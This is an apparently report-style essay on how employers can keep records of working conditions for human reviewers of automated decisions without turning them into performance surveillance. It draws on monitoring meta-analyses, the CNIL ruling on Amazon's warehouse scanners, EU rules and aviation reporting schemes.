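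The survey doesn't show how often records collected for safety are later used for appraisal. Some of the 47% may work for organisations that collected the records for appraisal from the beginning, and "improve" could mean training. Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive. But if nearly half of these organisations use records to monitor or improve staff performance, an employer that sets no limits on its conditions record should expect somebody to use it that way.

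### What monitoring does to stress and performance

Monitoring workers is linked to more stress, with no clear improvement in performance that might lead an employer to accept the intrusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. In studies that compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.23). Its correlation with overall performance was 0.05, and the confidence interval included zero.

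*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) analysed 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more likely to work against their employer's interests, for example by doing less than they had agreed to. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

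These effects are small. If an employer monitors half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.19 means about 58% of the monitored staff have above-average stress, compared with 42% of the others. With a correlation of 0.11, the figures are 54% and 46%. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects in real workplaces, where monitoring lasts longer.

The purpose of monitoring may affect staff performance. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, the correlation with performance was 0.16 (0.01 to 0.30) for monitoring done for safety or administrative reasons and −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) for monitoring with no stated purpose. The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference could be due to chance. The correlation with stress was between 0.15 and 0.19 whatever the purpose, though the figure for safety and administrative monitoring comes from only four samples. Telling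 staff that monitoring is for safety may therefore not make it less stressful.

The 2023 version of the analysis was less encouraging. According to Information for Practice's *Workplace surveillance is here, counting your mouse clicks and bathroom breaks*, it found that monitoring failed to improve performance, which declined further as monitoring intensified. Siegel and colleagues add that performance targets and feedback may worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction. This is a reason not to turn the benefit claims team's tested minimum of eight minutes per case into a personal target.

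These analyses cover many kinds of work and don't isolate how well reviewers catch a system's errors. They give an employer little reason to expect that monitoring individual reviewers will lead them to catch more errors, and some reason to expect that it will make their work more stressful.

### Sensors that read the operator

A roster shows how long operators have worked but not how alert they are, so employers may want to measure alertness directly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this idea in disaster response, where one operator may direct a swarm of drones. Researchers are exploring systems that estimate the operator's mental state from brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements. When the operator seems overloaded, the system shifts tasks to the drones.

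Longo expects employers to re-use such data for productivity rankings, promotion and discipline. Operators cannot freely refuse, because the employer asking for their consent also controls their job. The system measures them continuously, but they may not understand why it has taken a task away from them. Models trained on data from neurotypical people may also give wrong readings for neurodivergent operators, who could then be supervised more closely or judged less fit for work.

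Longo's report reviews existing literature, and its warning about function creep is a prediction, not a finding that employers have already misused such data. There is also a technical reason for caution. In *Looks Fine to Me*, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure.

Even a fairly accurate fatigue sensor would provide poor evidence against an individual. Suppose operators are dangerously tired in 50 out of every 1,000 hours, and a sensor detects 80% of those hours but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. The false warnings do little harm if each warning leads to a ten-minute break, but if each leads to an entry in a personnel file, about 70% of the entries are wrong.

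### What data protection law allows

In the EU and the UK, data protection law covers any data about an identifiable person. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect this data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means collecting and using only the data those purposes require, and storage limitation means keeping it only as long as they require.

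An employer that collected time stamps to detect overload would therefore struggle to justify using them to set bonuses. Purpose limitation gives staff less protection if the employer lists both purposes from the start. The employer must still show that the monitoring is necessary and doesn't intrude too far, which was the main dispute in a French case about Amazon's warehouses.

Workers in those warehouses use scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023, CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million (CNIL, *Employee monitoring*, 2024). It objected to three measures of individual workers. One flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous item, another flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and the third flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data on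 every worker for 31 days, when real-time data and, for example, weekly totals would have been enough.

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court accepted the three measures but agreed with CNIL about storage, and cut the fine to €15 million. According to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, the court held that the measures did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, or intrude excessively on workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions.

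PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court accepted the speed measure because Amazon used it to find storage errors, not to make people work at a certain pace, and the ten-minute measure because that measure ignored shorter pauses. The court described the third measure as covering only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. But Amazon could not show why it needed to keep the data from every measure for 31 days for purposes as different as reassigning workers and appraising them.

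Amazon had already responded to the fine before the ruling by switching off the speed measure and raising the threshold for idle scanners from 10 minutes to 30, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

An employer could argue from this ruling that it may flag any approval a reviewer makes within two seconds of opening a file. The argument is plausible if the flag leads someone to recheck the case. The ruling gives much less support for keeping every reviewer's timings for a month in case they prove useful. It also shows that the law may allow closer monitoring than is good for the work, so employers need more than legal advice to design a conditions record.

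### Emotion recognition and protection for overrides

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its explanatory text treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a camera that detects drowsiness in a control room, but it does cover software that infers boredom or frustration from a reviewer's face, unless the exception applies.

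In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. This limit is hard to apply in practice because the same camera can measure how often an operator's eyelids close and detect whether the operator looks annoyed. An employer would need to disable the second function, not just promise to ignore its results. Data protection law still applies to fatigue detection, even where the ban doesn't.

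The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter limits for companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. These companies may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while workers are not working. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

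The directive also requires the companies to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the authority to override them. Employers may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these staff for doing that job. This addresses the fear that kept counsellors in Poland's job centres from changing the software's categories. But job centres and hospitals are not labour platforms, so their reviewers would get this protection only from other laws or from their employer.

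Reviewers also need some individual records for legal protection. If a reviewer says that her employer cut her shifts because she overrode too many decisions, she has to show how many she overrode and when, which she can't do with a team average.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided crashing after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. They told their company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

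The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the sender. The FAA generally doesn't penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

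NASA can protect people who report problems because it neither employs nor licenses them. However, voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stay silent. A benefits office with a similar channel might learn why reviewers had stopped reading files, but it would still need to plant errors in files to measure how many mistakes reviewers missed.

EU Regulation 376/2014 extends protection to reports staff make to their own employer. Aviation staff must report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours, and employers may not punish them on the basis of what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A tired worker can therefore report an ordinary mistake without risking their job.

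Airlines also analyse data from routine flights, for example to find out where crews tend to approach a runway too fast. In many of these programmes, only a gatekeeper, often a pilot whom the union trusts, can link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper can ask the crew what happened and pass on the explanation without their names, which would be impossible if the data were fully anonymous. But removing names is not enough at a small airline, where a manager who knows the date and route may be able to work out who was flying.

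The long dispute over cockpit cameras shows that pilots' trust has limits. The NTSB has recommended cameras in airliner cockpits since 2000, but pilots' unions have objected that recordings could leak or that airlines could use them to discipline pilots. The argument resurfaced after an Air India airliner crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people. According to the preliminary report, both engines' fuel switches moved to cut-off just after take-off. The voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he hadn't. Video might have shown who, if anyone, moved the switches.

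The unions' objection is still reasonable, because cameras would film crews on every flight, while investigators would need the video after very few. Strict limits on access could reduce the risk of misuse but would not remove it, since even a well-protected recording can leak.

### Drowsiness warnings that leave no record

EU vehicle rules take a different approach. Regulation 2019/2144 requires new cars and lorries to have systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers, and these systems must process data in a closed loop. They may not record continuously or keep more data than they need to work. They must delete the data immediately after processing and may never make it available to third parties, so the driver's employer gets nothing from the system.

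This almost rules out function creep, because there is no stored data to re-use. It also prevents the employer from learning anything from the system. A haulage company could not use it to discover that half its drivers become drowsy on the same night route, and would have to find out another way, such as by asking them or comparing rosters with accident reports. The closed loop therefore works well for warning an operator in the moment, but not for a conditions record, which has to help an organisation improve staffing over months.

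### Recording the work before the person

An organisation can prevent much of the problem by asking what decision each piece of data will inform. To decide whether the benefit claims team needs more staff, managers need to know the number of cases and the hours available, but not who checked which case. The team's weekly record contained no reviewers' names, yet it showed that the team had 4.5 minutes per case when it needed 8.

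This works best for data about what managers assign. The time available per case doesn't depend on how fast reviewers work, so even in a team of one it doesn't measure that person's performance. Data on overrides and seeded errors can reflect individual performance because it depends on what reviewers do.

Organisations often try to hide individuals by reporting averages, but this fails in a small team. Suppose three reviewers clear an average of 480 cases each in one week. The next week one of them, Carla, is on leave, and the other two average 540. If n is the size of the full team, m its average and m′ the average without Carla, her count in the first week was about

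n × m − (n − 1) × m′ = 3 × 480 − 2 × 540 = 360

A manager can therefore estimate that Carla is a third slower than her colleagues, although no report mentions her. The estimate is exact only if the other two cleared the same number of cases in both weeks. If each person's weekly count varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 cases, the standard error of the estimate for a team of n people is √(2(n − 1)) × 20, or 40 cases for a team of three. This is far less than the 180-case gap between Carla and her colleagues.

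In a team of 30, the standard error would be about 152 cases, almost as large as the gap. But a manager who averaged the results of four separate absences could halve it to 76. Larger teams therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to identify individuals. Even when nobody is absent, if a team of three catches every seeded error, the manager knows that each member caught all of theirs.

A small team could report its results by quarter instead of by week, or combine them with those of a similar team. Both options make it slower or harder to notice when one team is in trouble. The organisation can partly make up for this by still reporting cases and hours every week, since these figures don't reveal anyone's performance and often show the trouble first.

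An organisation can test its arrangements by asking a manager to identify the slowest reviewer using only the data managers can open. If the manager succeeds, the averages are too fine-grained or too many people can access the underlying data.

### Keeping safety data apart from appraisal

Some individual data is useful for safety. A reviewer who misses several seeded errors of the same kind can learn from seeing them, and an auditor may need time stamps to check the team's reported hours. The organisation can decide who may read each kind of data and when to delete it. For the benefit claims team, the rules might look like this.

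| Data | Who can see it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, hours, targets, staffing requests and replies | Managers, reviewers and auditors | 5 years |
| Team's seeded-error results | Managers, reviewers and auditors | 5 years |
| Each reviewer's seeded-error results | That reviewer and the gatekeeper | 3 months |
| Time stamps for each case | The gatekeeper, and each reviewer for their own cases | 14 days |
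| Log of who decided each case | Staff who handle appeals and legal duties | As long as the law requires |

The periods are illustrative, and the organisation would have to justify each one. If auditors check the time stamps every week, keeping them for 14 days leaves time to follow up a discrepancy. Keeping them for a year would need another reason, and the possibility that the data might be useful was not a sufficient reason in Amazon's case.

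The decision log in the last row is the weak point. It has to name the reviewer, and the organisation may have to keep it for six months or more, so a manager with access could count each person's cases even without time stamps. Deleting the stamps after 14 days would then achieve little. The organisation also has to restrict access to the log and record who opens it and why.

The gatekeeper should not set anyone's pay or answer to someone who does. A small employer with nobody suitable could use an outside auditor or a union representative. The organisation could test the separation by having a manager request a reviewer's seeded-error results for a mock appraisal. If the manager gets them, the rule is not being enforced. Publishing how many real requests the gatekeeper grants and refuses would also show whether exceptions are becoming routine.

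Reviewers need access to their own data so that they can correct mistakes and, if necessary, prove that the employer penalised them for overriding. They also need a say before the employer uses the data for a new purpose, because hearing about it afterwards leaves them little choice. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, normally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. That supports openness, but doesn't show that openness makes monitoring less stressful or reviews more accurate.

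### When a reviewer is negligent

Team averages can hide a reviewer who approves everything unread, and the people whose cases that reviewer handles deserve protection too. A gatekeeper can often find such a reviewer with few test cases. If reviewers who do the job properly catch 75% of seeded errors, the chance that one of them misses eight in a row is 0.25⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. Eight straight misses therefore justify asking the reviewer what happened, although the cause may be illness or a fault in the test.

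Missing all eight test cases is much weaker evidence of negligence when working conditions are bad. If a heavy caseload has reduced everyone's detection rate to 20%, a typical reviewer has a 17% chance of missing all eight. An employer therefore has to provide workable conditions before it can tell a negligent reviewer from an overloaded one. Even then, eight test cases are too few to rank reviewers who are all doing the work.

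Case-by-case tests don't protect people from an operator who looks away at the wrong moment. Uber's team averages would not have revealed that the operator in Tempe was watching a television show. A closed-loop warning might have made her look up, but Uber would not have known if she had ignored it. The case for watching individuals is much stronger where a lapse can kill someone within seconds. The employer could let a gatekeeper check a random sample of recordings from every operator and pass on only serious or repeated breaches. This is still surveillance, but operators would know its limits in advance. It would also be more likely to catch a breach than Uber's practice of waiting for someone to report one.

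### Access after serious harm

Investigators sometimes need to know exactly what one person saw and did. Cockpit voice recorders show how an organisation can allow this without letting managers browse the records. The recorder overwrites its oldest audio, so most conversations disappear. After an accident, investigators preserve the recording. In the United States, the law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, though it can release relevant parts of a transcript.

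A review team's time stamps could likewise be deleted after 14 days unless someone outside the team's management ordered them kept because of serious harm. The organisation should define serious harm in advance, since a manager who wanted the data could otherwise call any complaint serious harm.

Harm that is discovered late is harder to investigate. In the Cigna case, the outside review came after seven months, when data kept for only 14 days would have been deleted. Investigators would still have the decision log and the team's record for that week, which could show that doctors had no time to read files, but they might not be able to tell how long one doctor had spent on one claim. An organisation whose errors typically surface after months may be able to justify keeping the data longer, sealed in the meantime.

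Longo distinguishes three explanations for investigators to consider: the person may have been overloaded or not competent for the task, knowingly broken a rule, or reasonably disagreed with it. Overload calls for changing the work, and a deliberate violation may call for discipline. If a reviewer rejected a recommendation because the rule behind it seemed unfair, the rule may be at fault.

### When employers blame the conditions

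Employers could also use a conditions record to excuse themselves. A benefits office that had wrongly cut someone's payments might say that its staff were overloaded, as if no one controlled their workload. In the benefit claims team's case, the record would undermine that excuse because it shows that the head of operations set the two-day target and refused the request for more reviewers. Overload may explain why a reviewer missed the error, but it doesn't excuse the people who knew about it and could have reduced it.

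The record therefore names managers but leaves out most information about individual reviewers. This difference is justified, though some managers may consider it unfair, because a target or a refused request affects every case the team handles, and setting targets is an official act for which managers already have to answer. The record doesn't need to track managers' personal work habits, such as how quickly they read email.

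A more serious problem is that employers may avoid writing down facts that could be used against them in court. The head of operations could refuse the extra reviewers by telephone and leave the field blank. Staff can limit this by entering their own requests, which stay marked as unanswered until someone replies. But they cannot make an employer keep a conditions record, and the AI Act doesn't require one.
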